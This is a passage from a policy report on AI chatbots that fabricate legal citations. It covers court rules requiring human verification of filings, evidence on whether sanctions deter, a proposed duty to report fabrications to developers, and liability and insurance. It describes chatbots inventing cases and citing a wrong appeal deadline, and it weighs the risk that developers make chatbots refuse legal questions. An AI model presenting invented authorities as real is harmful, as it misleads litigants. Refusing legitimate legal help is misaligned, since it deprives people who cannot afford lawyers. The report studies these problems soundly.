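The same article describes the most demanding rule, from the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there certifies that a human has independently verified that:

- the authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the point made;
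- the filing complies with the court's rules and the signer's ethical duties.

The third item would cover the chatbot that cited a real 30-day appeal deadline to someone who had 60 days. Baker Botts reads the Texas proposal as not going that far. But a person without legal training may certify in good faith that a case supports her argument and still be wrong. The penalties include losing the appeal.

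Since September 2025, a court rule has required California courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. For people who file papers, *Commit or Abstain?* describes only a State Bar proposal that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The State Bar had not adopted it by October 2026, and it would not bind self-represented litigants. Connecticut state judges now require both lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify whatever AI produces and threaten penalties that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

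Some judges and courts have rules for people who use AI to prepare filings. Sawicki (2026), in *Texas Federal Judge Requires Confirmation Of AI Checks*, reports that Judge Ernest Gonzalez requires lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that they have checked any filing they created or edited with AI. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* reports that another federal court in Texas at first applied its AI rule only to self-represented people. In October 2025, the court announced that it would revise the rule because lawyers were using AI too.

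A certificate can warn people just before they file, when they still have time to check their citations. But it gives honest AI users an extra task, and people who hide their AI use can avoid it. A rule that covers all filings avoids this problem, but a self-represented person may never read it. A court could combine the two by printing a short warning on its filing form, with a link to a free citation lookup.

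### Whether sanctions deter

Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year while courts were increasing the penalties. They quote a federal court in Indiana that found lesser sanctions "insufficient to deter the conduct". But more people were also using AI for legal work, so penalties could have made each user more careful while the total still rose. Charlotin's count fell during 2026, but better models may explain the fall, so it does not show that penalties deterred anyone.

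Comparing lawyers with self-represented people gives a rough test of whether heavier penalties deter false citations, because lawyers face larger fines and can lose their licences. If heavier penalties worked much better, the share of cases involving lawyers should have fallen. That share has hardly changed in Charlotin's database. But Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year, which would fit deterrence better but could also mean that more people without lawyers now use chatbots.

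A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. Judges in Colorado and Washington have said this is one reason self-represented people file false citations. A warning may be enough for many of them, but the available counts can't show whether it is, because people reappear in the database only if they reoffend, as Obi did in Illinois.

A better study would count false citations in a random sample of all filings from similar courts, before and after only one of them changed its rule. Florida's new rule provides a starting date, but it replaced local certificates in some places, so its effect would be hard to separate from theirs. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

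### Reporting false citations to the developer

None of the court rules described here requires anyone to tell the developer about a fabricated case, even though the information is already in public records. UNC Law Library reports that, as of 5 June 2026, LexisNexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations, and Westlaw to 797. Both publishers also try not to link the false citations to other cases, although some wrong links have been made. The warnings protect readers of later decisions but do not correct the model that invented the case.

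A developer could collect the false citations from such decisions and test whether its current model still produces them or confirms them as real. To find the cause, it would also need to know which model wrote the answer and what the user had asked, but court orders often leave this out. Florida's local courts can no longer require people to disclose their use of AI, which removes one possible source of this information.

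A reporting duty could fill the gap, though no existing rule imposes one. A court that found a fabricated case would record which tool produced it and send its order to the developer. With the litigant's consent, the court could attach the part of the chat that produced the citation. The developer would have to keep a record and publish what it changed. Reporting would take courts some time, and litigants might reasonably refuse to share chats that reveal their legal strategy. The records would also leave out any harm that never reaches a court.

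### Insurance, liability and the risk that legal help disappears

Reporting the harm to the developer does not compensate the user. Insurance could, if a law required developers to insure users against fabricated cases. Insurers would then have a reason to charge developers less if their chatbots look up citations. No American state appears to require such insurance. New York's chatbot bill and the federal AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue developers, but neither had become law as of the latest reports.

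The main objection to making developers repay these losses is that developers might respond by refusing legal questions, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Suppose one legal conversation in 2,000 leads to a $1,000 loss that the developer must repay. That costs an average of 50 cents per conversation, or 5 cents if citation lookups prevent nine tenths of the losses. A paid service could absorb 5 cents, but a free chatbot that earns 2 cents per conversation would still lose money, which gives its developer a reason to refuse.

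Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making developers liable only when a chatbot presents an invented case as real without looking it up. Developers could then avoid most claims at low cost by checking citations and marking those they can't confirm. In Demir's test, the cheapest decision model cost about 1.2 cents per 1,000 questions, though checking whole court decisions would cost more. Such a law would not help someone who lost money because a chatbot misrepresented a real case, an error that is harder for developers to prevent.

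Leaving users to bear the consequences of false citations can also deprive them of legal help. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented people may stop using AI if they face large sanctions and have no reliable way to check its citations. Lawyers and their clients, who can pay for legal databases, would keep using it.
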